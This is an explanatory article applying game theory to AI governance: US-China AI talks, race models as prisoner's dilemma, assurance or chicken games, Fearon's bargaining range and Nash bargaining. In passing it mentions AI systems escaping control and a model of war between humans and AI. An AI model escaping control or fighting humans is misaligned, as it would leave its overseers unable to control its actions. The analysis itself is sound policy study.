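# Game Theory in AI Governance Negotiations: Bargaining, Signalling, Commitment and Cooperation

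## Who is negotiating over AI, and what game theory adds

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Mathematicians and economists developed most of it in the 1940s and 1950s, and strategists soon used it to think about nuclear weapons and arms control. Since the 2010s, researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence. A few governments and companies are building increasingly capable AI systems, and how fast each one works depends partly on how fast it expects the others to work.

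Much of the bargaining is over how fast AI development should go and what limits it should have. A restraint agreement is any deal, formal or tacit, in which AI developers or states limit or slow some AI development. Game theory can help analyze who would want such a deal, who would keep it, and why it might fail even if everyone would gain from it.

### The parties

The United States and China matter most. Chinese developers trail American ones by some months on benchmarks of general capability, according to *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, an essay by Qian, a scholar at the research institute GovAI. The US government also uses export licences to control who may buy the advanced chips that Nvidia and other American companies design.

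Other states have less bargaining power. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes machines that chip factories need. According to El Balad's *China and the Netherlands agree to strengthen international cooperation* (in Arabic), the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, joined his Chinese counterpart in Beijing in calling for international rules on military AI, and he rejected an American bill to tighten limits on selling chip-making equipment to China. Developing countries have little computing power to bargain with, but both big powers want them as customers and allies. Xi Jinping has offered them open-source AI and help building their own capabilities, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

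Companies are also involved. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed an accord with the White House on how they will control their own models. According to the summary of CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials met them on 3 December 2026 and set a deadline of the end of the month for having an external auditor, and a target of the end of January for a meeting of an independent board committee. The main Chinese developers include Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

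All of these parties answer to somebody. Companies need investors' money and employees who could work elsewhere. Governments need the support of legislatures and, in the United States, voters. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants an urgent pause in advanced AI development. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that voters from both parties showed in the November midterm elections that they opposed the unchecked growth of data centres. It also described a cabinet split, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favouring the sale of American chips to China and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent taking a harder line. "The United States wants" is therefore always shorthand for the positions of several groups, and a deal abroad also has to win approval at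 home.

### Where the talks between governments stand

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they expect to meet again in Miami in December. AI joined their agenda through trade. On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Chip export controls were not up for negotiation (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI as part of the latest round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

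The Washington summit turned this into a standing arrangement. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese government announcing both in almost the same words, but using "AI" throughout. Yet the White House had said that both sides agreed to use Trump's term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Berkowitz also pointed to a larger gap, which was that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. On 28 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman added that China wants the United Nations to be the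 main channel for governing AI, with the dialogue with the United States alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reported. At the meeting, on 19 November, both presidents instead agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes and to rule out autonomous AI for major military actions, Bessent told CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported his remarks.

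This is thin evidence for an agreement. VOA noted that the understanding does not appear in any of the written statements that followed the talks. Chinese state media quoted Xi on keeping AI under human control, but the passage reproduced in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is general and does not mention weapons or armies. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

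Trump went further on 20 November, announcing that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ reported that he gave no details or date. The day before, he had told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". It is unclear whether the dialogue also met in November. By early December, the two governments had agreed to talk, to warn each other and, according to Bessent, to keep humans in command of major military action. They have published nothing that requires either of them to slow AI development.

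### Bargaining without talking

All of that is explicit negotiation, in which the parties exchange proposals in words and try to agree on terms. Rivals also bargain tacitly, when one side acts, watches how the other responds, and adjusts. A company that delays a release in the hope that its competitors will do the same is bargaining, even if it never talks to them.

A possible example comes from the same week in November. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced new controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, and the rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule may slow several Chinese developers, perhaps considerably, whereas the explicit talks have so far slowed nobody. Moonshot's major releases,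 now about six months apart, could slip to more than a year apart if it lost all access to overseas computing, a person familiar with the company said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

It is harder to say whether the rule is a bargaining move. Officials will consider licences case by case, so Washington could later loosen the rule in return for something. But Bessent has described chip limits and the American lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, and a government that only wanted to stay ahead would pass the same rule. Conduct is often more believable than words because it requires a sacrifice, but it is also easier to misread, and Chinese officials cannot tell from the rule alone which motive is behind it.

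### A game in four cells

A game theorist describes a situation like this in terms of players, strategies, payoffs and information. The players are the decision-makers, here two governments, A and B. A strategy is a player's complete plan, such as "hold back" or "hold back until the other side races, then race". A payoff is a number that ranks how much a player values an outcome, all things considered. It is not an amount of money, and it already includes any fear the government has of an accident or any concern for other countries. Information is what each player knows about the other's moves, abilities and aims when it chooses.

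Suppose that each government can either hold back or race, and must choose before seeing the other's choice. Each receives a payoff of T = 5 if it races alone, C = 3 if both hold back, R = 1 if both race, and S = 0 if it holds back alone. Many textbooks use R for the reward of cooperating, but here it always refers to both racing. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
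|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 from holding back and 5 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from holding back and 1 from racing. Racing is better for A in both cases. The table is symmetrical, so the same is true for B, and both race and get 1 each.

That outcome is a Nash equilibrium (named after the mathematician John Nash), a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Let u<sub>A</sub>(a, b) be A's payoff when A plays a and B plays b, and let u<sub>B</sub>(a, b) be B's. The pair (a\*, b\*) is an equilibrium if u<sub>A</sub>(a\*, b\*) ≥ u<sub>A</sub>(a, b\*) for every a that A could choose, and u<sub>B</sub>(a\*, b\*) ≥ u<sub>B</sub>(a\*, b) for every b that B could choose. Checking each cell shows that the mutual race is the only equilibrium. Under mutual restraint, either player could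 move from 3 to 5 by racing. In the two lopsided cells, the player holding back could move from 0 to 1 by racing too. In the mutual race, a player who stopped racing alone would drop from 1 to 0.

Both governments would rather have 3 than 1, yet they end up with 1. That outcome is stable because it is an equilibrium, but this doesn't make it good. If A switches from mutual restraint to racing, A gains 2 and B loses 3. If B then switches too, B gains 1 and A loses 4. Each switch benefits the government that makes it but harms the other by more, so both end up 2 worse off than under mutual restraint. This can happen without either government being foolish or malicious.

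Talking alone does not fix this. Suppose A and B meet and promise to hold back. If nothing else has changed, each still gets 5 by breaking the promise while the other keeps it, and each is still safer racing if it doubts the other. A useful deal therefore has to change the payoffs, what the players know, or whether they will meet again. A simple test of any proposed agreement is whether each side would still want to keep it the day after signing. A channel for reporting accidents passes fairly easily, because each side gives up little by using it and neither wants a misunderstanding. A limit on the pace of development would fail with the payoffs in the table above. That may be partly why the September summit produced a channel but not a limit, though the two governments have plenty of other reasons to start small.

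Payoffs in this order make the game a prisoner's dilemma, but whether the real AI race has this order is disputed. The argument so far depends only on the order, so both sides would still race if the 5 were replaced with 50. The sizes matter once a player has to weigh risks, or a gain today against a loss next year.

A more serious worry is that real governments may not know their own payoffs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. In the table, this is the fear of ending up with S. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable slowing down, and none of them had a clear answer. Their implicit answer seemed to be that a larger lead is always better. If so, no measured gap would ever move American policy towards restraint,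 and a model in which the United States slows down at a fixed lead would misrepresent its behaviour.

### Four authors

Four writers supply most of the ideas about how players can move from the bad outcome to the better one, or why they don't. None of the works discussed here is about AI.

The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that most conflicts are bargaining situations, because even enemies share an interest in avoiding the worst outcomes. He studied how people coordinate without talking, by settling on an option that each expects the other to find obvious. He also showed that a negotiator can gain by giving up some of its freedom to act.

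The political scientist James Fearon asked in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) why rational states fight. War is costly, so there should usually be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. His two main answers were that states have private information that they have reason to misrepresent, and that they cannot always commit to keeping a deal.

In "Diplomacy and Domestic Politics" (1988), Robert Putnam, also a political scientist, described negotiators as sitting at two tables at once, one with foreign counterparts and one with the people at home who must approve the result, and a deal has to be acceptable at both. A negotiator who is weak at home may even get better terms abroad by credibly saying "my legislature will never accept that."

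Ken Binmore, a British mathematician and economist, set out his view of cooperation in *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (two volumes, 1994 and 1998) and *Natural Justice* (2005). He dismisses attempts to prove that rational players would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. On his account, cooperation lasts when people deal with each other repeatedly and each benefits more from keeping the arrangement than from breaking it. Binmore was writing about societies, which have no outside authority to enforce their basic rules. The United States and China likewise have no authority above them to enforce an agreement between them.

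## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Binmore's conclusion that rational players will not cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma applies to the AI race only if the race has that game's payoffs. If the four payoffs are ordered differently, both sides might willingly keep an agreement to hold back, or they might mostly argue about which of them should stop. Opponents of a slowdown often assume that the race is a prisoner's dilemma and conclude that any such agreement would collapse.

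### Three orderings

A prisoner's dilemma has the order T > C > R > S, as in the running example of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

In an assurance game, C is greater than T and R is greater than S, so each side wants to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to race if it expects the other to race. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

In chicken, the order is T > C > S > R, so a mutual race is the worst outcome for both. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each driver wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash.

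| Game | Order | Stable outcomes | What an agreement has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > C > R > S | Both race | Change the payoffs, or rely on repeated play |
| Assurance game | C > T and R > S | Both hold back, or both race | Convince each side that the other will hold back |
| Chicken | T > C > S > R | One races and the other holds back | Settle which side gives way |

Suppose inspectors tell government A that government B is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma this changes nothing, because A was going to race anyway. In an assurance game A now holds back too. In chicken A now races, because it has learned that it can do so without the disaster of both racing. So the same inspection system could be useless, very valuable or harmful, depending on the payoffs.

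Two governments can also be playing different games on different issues. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how language models handle strategic conflicts, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Whether a capability race is actually a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous racing is.

### Adding a disaster to the example

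Suppose that if one or both sides race, there is a probability d of a disaster that leaves both with 0. The expected payoff is now 5(1 − d) for racing alone and 1 − d for a mutual race. Mutual restraint still gives 3 because nobody is racing, and holding back alone still gives 0.

Racing alone is worse than mutual restraint when 5(1 − d) < 3, which means d > 0.4. The game is then an assurance game, because a government that expects its rival to show restraint does best to do the same. If d is below 0.4, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Even in the assurance game, a government that expects its rival to race does better by racing, which yields 1 − d, than by showing restraint, which yields 0. Both governments could therefore still end up racing.

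How confident does A have to be? Let q be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will hold back. Holding back gives A an expected qC + (1 − q)S, and racing gives it qT + (1 − q)R. Holding back is better when q(C − T) > (1 − q)(R − S). Solving for q gives the threshold:

q\* = (R − S) / ((C − T) + (R − S))

Here C − T is what A loses by racing when the other side holds back, and R − S is what A loses by holding back when the other side races.

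| d | T | C | R | S | Game | q\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | none |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | Assurance | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 3 | 0.4 | 0 | Assurance | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0 | Assurance | 0.09 |

If d is just above 0.4, A would hold back only if it were almost certain that B would too. If d is 0.8, A would hold back even if it thought B would probably race.

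A payoff of 0 is mild for a disaster, since it makes the disaster no worse than losing the race. If the disaster is worth −15 instead, the game becomes an assurance game at d = 0.1 rather than 0.4. In general, the game changes at d = (T − C)/(T − D), where D is the payoff from the disaster and T is the payoff from racing alone and avoiding it. If a government regards extinction as far worse than victory is good, even a small d is enough to make the game an assurance game.

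S does not appear in that formula, so the fear of losing the race cannot by itself turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does raise q\*, the confidence needed. If holding back alone gave an average payoff of −2 rather than 0, q\* at d = 0.5 would rise from 0.5 to 0.83.

The race can become a game of Chicken if a second racer adds a lot of danger. If the disaster payoff stays at −15, but the probability of disaster is 0.05 with one racer and 0.3 with two, the payoffs become T = 4, C = 3, S = −0.75 and R = −3.8. Each government would then like to race alone, but if the other were already racing, it would rather lose than join.

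### What the published models assume

The formal literature largely starts with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, teams compete to build AI first, and each decides how much safety to sacrifice for speed. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, credit it with showing how the teams' abilities, their hostility and their knowledge of one another affect the danger. They add that it leaves out the incentives behind each team's decision to invest in the race.

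Their own model, written for the research organisation RAND, focuses on those incentives. Two identical countries each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. The country that builds it receives a payoff of A, and the other receives a payoff of B. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war.

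Accelerating against a baseline rival therefore adds g = (0.5 − x)(A − B) to a country's expected payoff and subtracts c from it. If g is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, then g = 2. With c = 1, the payoffs are T = 7, C = 6, R = 5 and S = 3. With c = 3, they are T = 5, C = 6, R = 3 and S = 1. The confidence threshold simplifies to q\* = g/c, because R − S equals g and C − T equals c − g. With c = 3, each country needs to be at least two-thirds sure that the other will stay at baseline.

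The RAND model also has a version that runs over time. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI progress. Let b be a country's return when both choose baseline, and f its return when it accelerates alone. If each country sticks to one strategy until AGI arrives, mutual baseline is stable when

((1 − p)/p)(g − c) < b − f.

With g = 2, c = 1 and p = 0.9, the left side is about 0.11, so the slower path has to earn only about 0.11 more per round. At p = 0.5 it has to earn 1 more. The prize therefore matters less when AGI is distant. This doesn't necessarily favour restraint, because a country that accelerates alone may well earn more along the way, from better products and more customers. In that case b − f is negative, and a long wait could undo restraint even where c is larger than g. Abraham and colleagues estimate neither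 return. They show that restraint is easier to sustain if countries can punish past racing, which is discussed in the section on repeated play.

They rule out chicken as unrealistic, but this depends on their assumption that a single accelerating country causes the whole cost c. If the first country to accelerate added less than g to the cost and the second added more than g, their payoffs would also produce chicken.

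Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race is an assurance game. They consider artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far better than people at nearly everything, and they grant two assumptions that advocates of racing make: that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. They then argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous:

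- A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished.
- ASI would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very fast, which is also when people would find it hardest to control.
- Whoever controlled it could overpower their own country's institutions as well as foreign armies.

So each state should prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. Their example assigns payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the argument requires this order. With these payoffs, q\* is 1/9, which is why they think imperfect verification could be enough.

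They say that the required confidence falls as the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race widens. Strictly, it depends on the gap between mutual restraint (C) and racing alone (T). If racing alone were worth 9.9 instead of 2, mutual restraint would still be far better than a mutual race, but the required confidence, q\*, would be about 0.91. Their conclusion therefore depends on racing alone being nearly as bad as a mutual race. The danger to domestic institutions is the weakest reason to believe this, because a leader who expected to hold the new power might count it as a benefit.

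*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models two unequal sides, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose to race or to pause. A racer that wins causes a catastrophe with probability 0.15, a figure they base loosely on surveys of AI researchers, while a side that pauses is slower but safe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe does harm K to each side (written C in the paper). The parameter σ sets how loosely capability predicts who wins.

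With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and no gap between the two sides, the formulas give thresholds for K of about 1.6 and 8.9. Both sides race if K is below the lower threshold. Between the thresholds, the game is an assurance game. Above the upper threshold, each side would pause even if the other raced. Doubling σ lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because sprinting then does less to secure victory.

Suppose one side has a lead and would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. Once K exceeds about 1.4, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, but the follower keeps racing against a paused leader until K reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while the follower tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Above 3.6, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome, so neither side has to trust the other. If K is high enough, the same is true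 without any lead. In this model, a lead makes the leader easier to persuade to pause and the follower harder. That fits poorly with what Qian heard in Washington, where no lead seemed large enough to justify slowing down.

Roussel and colleagues present their result as a case for a moratorium, but a mutual pause in their formulas still ends with one side building ASI safely. Their model is about careful development and applies less well to an agreement under which nobody builds ASI.

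*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result. In a nuclear standoff, a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive, because waiting preserves the peace. In the paper's model of the AGI race, waiting does not change the chance of catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when a player deploys. The running example leads to the same result if mutual restraint carries the same risk d as a race. C falls to 3(1 − d) while T is 5(1 − d), and racing is better at every d below 1.

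Much of the disagreement between these models is about whether restraint by the players would remove the danger. If one company among many holds back, the danger may remain, since another company could build the same system a few months later. It is much more plausible that restraint would work if the players are two governments that together control most of the world's advanced computing.

### How people behave in a race game

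*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people raced for money, and analyses the choices of 338 participants recruited online. Each participant played a company competing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Each earned 1 point for the round if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

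Players who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race, but only if they won or tied. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Suppose each player must choose between always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe over the expected nine rounds, and let m be the maximum risk. Each player's payoff is 59 if both play Safe and 68(1 − m) if both play Unsafe. If only one plays Unsafe, that player's payoff is 121.6(1 − m) and the other's is 5.4. Mutual Unsafe play is the only equilibrium when m is below about 0.515, and mutual Safe play is the only one when m is above about 0.921. Between those values, both are equilibria. Below about 0.132, the players prefer mutual Unsafe play to mutual Safe play, which game theorists call deadlock.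 The group with a 10% maximum risk was therefore in a deadlock, and the 60% and 90% groups were in assurance games.

Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the comparison between 60% and 90% and found no difference. People's general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. If only the two simple strategies were available, the 90% group should have found Safe play much easier to choose than the 60% group, because q\* is about 0.03 at a maximum risk of 90% and 0.68 at 60%. But players had better options than these two. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win, at little risk. Once Fernández Domingos and Han add strategies that copy the opponent's last move, always playing Safe is not an equilibrium in any of the three groups.

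The opponent's last choice mattered more. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but the statistical support is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That effect was barely significant in one of the two fullest analyses and not significant in the other. These findings were also exploratory, as the researchers looked for them after their original hypotheses failed.

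The experiment is only a partial guide to AI. A setback in the game hurt only the winner, so a player could stay safe by losing, whereas an AI disaster might hurt everyone. The players were also members of the public with a few pounds at stake. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with language models as players and extends it to more than two companies. The models followed more extreme policies than people did, which is a reason not to use them as stand-ins for human negotiators.

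### Perceived risk and actual risk

Governments act on their own estimates of the risk. If the true d is 0.6 but both governments think it is 0.2, each believes that racing alone is worth 4, and they race as they would in a prisoner's dilemma.

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an essay on a personal website, uses this point to argue that the dilemma could be permanent. Overfishing does visible damage and shrinks the reward for cheating, so fishing nations can eventually come to prefer mutual restraint. An AGI race may not lead to the same change, because capability does not run out with use, a rival's safety failures are hard to see, and there may be only one round. The dilemma holds even if the prize is not real, as long as decision-makers believe in it. But the essay concedes that the prize is worth having only if the winner can control what it builds. If both sides came to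 doubt that, the game would move towards a stag hunt.

Roussel and colleagues think this change in beliefs has begun. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures; the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year; and the government safety institutes that followed. These events show that concern spread quickly, but not that any government became willing to give up a lead. Most of the evidence also dates from 2023 and 2024.

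More recent statements point in different directions. In September 2026, Trump opposed calls for a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). Xi warned in July of the risk of losing control of AI, according to *AI的囚徒困境 惟賴默契與互信* (in Chinese), a World Journal commentary that describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma. The commentary also notes that China had officially dismissed calls to slow down as a delaying tactic by American AI companies. These public remarks are weak evidence of what either leader privately believes, a problem discussed in the section on hidden information.

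Restraint is stable in the running example only if both governments put d above 0.4 and each is confident enough that the other will act on a similar belief. Suppose that A puts d at 0.2 and B puts it at 0.6. A races whatever B does. B would prefer mutual restraint, but if it knows A's view, it expects A to race. Racing too then gives B 0.4, while restraint gives it 0, so both race.

This also means that a mistaken belief about the game can be self-fulfilling. Two governments may both have assurance payoffs, but if each thinks the other sees a prisoner's dilemma, each expects the other to race and so races too. Evidence that reaches both at once could correct this belief more effectively than private warnings to either. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September might carry such evidence, if they use it to report how a system escaped control as well as that it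 did.

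## Which deals both sides would accept, and how the gains are divided

In the four-cell table, mutual restraint is a single outcome worth 3 to each government, but real restraint agreements can have different terms. An agreement could cap both countries' training runs at the same size, let the leader keep its lead, or have one side slow down in return for chips. Some of these deals would leave a government worse off than having no deal. The rest, which every side prefers to no deal, make up the bargaining range.

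### Fearon's bargaining range

In an example from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), two people can split $100 in any way they agree on, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Each person's share can therefore fall anywhere between $30 and $70, a range equal to the $40 the fight would cost them together.

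More generally, let the whole stake be worth 1. A wins a conflict with probability p, and the conflict costs A an amount a and B an amount b. A then expects p − a from fighting and B expects 1 − p − b. If a deal gives A a share x and B the rest, both prefer it to fighting when

p − a < x < p + b.

With p = 0.6, a = 0.1 and b = 0.15, both sides prefer any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 to fighting. If p rises to 0.8, the range becomes 0.7 to 0.95. A's greater strength gets it a larger share, but there are still deals that both sides prefer to fighting. This is why Fearon thinks that one side's expectation of winning doesn't explain a war.

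The argument depends on three assumptions: there is a true probability that A would win, even if neither side knows it; neither side likes gambling for its own sake; and the sides can divide the stake as finely as they like. Rational governments can still miss a deal that both would prefer, because of hidden information or because they cannot trust each other to keep the deal. Later sections cover both problems.

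### From war to an AI race

For AI, the conflict could be an unrestrained race. Then p is A's chance of finishing first, and a and b include the money spent, the safety work skipped and the trade lost. The share x is harder to interpret because governments are dividing computing power, access to each other's markets, the benefits of AI systems and influence over the rules all at once, so x is best read as the value to A of its whole package. Having several issues to negotiate makes a deal easier to reach, since each side can give up what it values less.

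*GPS-Bench* (2026) illustrates what such packages might look like by simulating the dispute over chip exports with AI agents that play governments, chipmakers and AI laboratories. Left to themselves, the agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese members. When the rules required each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 attempts succeeded. The resulting deals exchanged computing power for safety measures and market access for an end to retaliation, and allowed trade in chips below a verified performance threshold. They excluded the most advanced chips. The simulation is a source of ideas for deals, but hardly evidence of what the real governments would accept.

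The range of acceptable deals also depends on how much winning is worth, because Fearon's a and b measure costs relative to that value. If AI turns out to be worth ten times as much and the costs of racing stay the same, a and b fall to 0.01 and 0.015, and the range shrinks to between 0.59 and 0.615. The risk of a shared disaster has the opposite effect, because a disaster would destroy the prize itself. Suppose racing carries a 20% chance of leaving both sides with nothing but their costs, and a deal removes this danger. With the original costs, A now expects 0.38 from racing and B expects 0.17, so the range widens to between 0.38 and 0.83. A government that thinks advanced AI is enormously valuable therefore has little room for a deal if it also thinks AI is fairly safe, but plenty if it thinks AI is dangerous.

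The ability to commit sabotage also changes the range of deals both sides would accept. If B could damage A's data centres badly enough to raise A's cost from 0.1 to 0.2, A would accept as little as 0.4. B, the weaker side, can gain this leverage without ever sabotaging anything, provided A believes it might.

### Can the sides divide a decisive advantage?

Fearon's third explanation for war is that some stakes are indivisible, though he finds this less convincing than hidden information or broken promises. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, began with a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which could not be divided. But states can usually make a stake divisible by paying each other, linking it to other issues, taking turns or drawing lots. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.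 Fearon mostly blames domestic politics when states fail to find such compromises.

A decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals, looks like a much harder case than a throne. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds to the definition that the holder could keep this position indefinitely. Only one state can have it. Payment doesn't obviously help, since the holder could take the money back, and taking turns would require the first holder to step down voluntarily. A lottery has the same problem. (A race is already a lottery of sorts, and an expensive one.)

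However, all of these solutions fail because nobody can make the winner keep a promise to share. If the winner could bind itself to share, the two sides could divide the benefits as they would any other good. So this is mainly a commitment problem, which the section on shifting power discusses.

The two sides also have less to bargain over once one is far ahead. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to conflict between people and AI systems rather than between states, and notes that the costs of conflict fall as the gap in power becomes extreme. If p = 0.98, a = 0.01 and b = 0.02, A's share in an acceptable deal runs from 0.97 to 1. B therefore gets at most 3%, so the weaker side needs to negotiate before the gap grows that large.

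The sides could instead agree that nobody builds such a system, or they could build it together. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals for joint development, including a "Multinational AGI Consortium". A joint project would divide control over the system before anyone knows how powerful it is, although one country would still have to host the computers.

AI is far from certain to give anyone such an advantage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that Fearon himself expects countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. Others they cite think spying would make any lead short-lived. Katzke and Futerman add that if AI spread gradually through economies, as industrial technology did, rivals could keep rough military parity. The stakes would then be markets, growth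 and a military edge, all of which are matters of degree.

Beliefs about the value of winning can still leave no deal that both sides would accept. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets the value of a cooperative agreement at 1 for each side and the value of a catastrophe at 0, and measures the value of winning the race on the same scale. Suppose losing is also worth 0, a race has a 20% chance of catastrophe, and the leader has an 80% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe.

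- If winning is worth 2, the leader expects 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 from racing and the laggard expects 0.32. The leader would refuse a plain agreement worth 1, but the laggard could add concessions worth anything between 0.28 and 0.68 and both would gain.
- If winning is worth 3, they expect 1.92 and 0.48. The leader now wants concessions worth at least 0.92, and the laggard will give no more than 0.52, so there is no deal.

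The second case violates Fearon's assumption that governments are not risk-seeking. A government that values total victory three times as much as an equal peace would choose a 50% chance of total victory over that peace.

### Nash's rule for choosing one deal

Inside the range, every deal beats failure, but each side wants a different one. The best-known prediction is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. Call these fallbacks F<sub>A</sub> and F<sub>B</sub>, and the payoffs from a deal u<sub>A</sub> and u<sub>B</sub>. The solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two gains:

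(u<sub>A</sub> − F<sub>A</sub>)(u<sub>B</sub> − F<sub>B</sub>)

Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. It never selects a deal if another would make one player better off without making the other worse off. It treats identical players identically, doesn't depend on the units used to measure payoffs, and gives the same result if a deal it didn't select becomes unavailable.

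Suppose A and B have 100 to divide, with fallbacks of 40 and 20. If A gets x, the product of their gains over these fallbacks is (x − 40)(80 − x), which is largest at x = 60. A then gets 60 and B gets 40, so each gains 20. When payoffs add up to a fixed total like this, each side gets its fallback plus half of what remains after both fallbacks are subtracted. With fallbacks F<sub>A</sub> and F<sub>B</sub>, A's share is (100 + F<sub>A</sub> − F<sub>B</sub>)/2.

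| A's fallback | B's fallback | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 40 | 10 | 65 | 35 |
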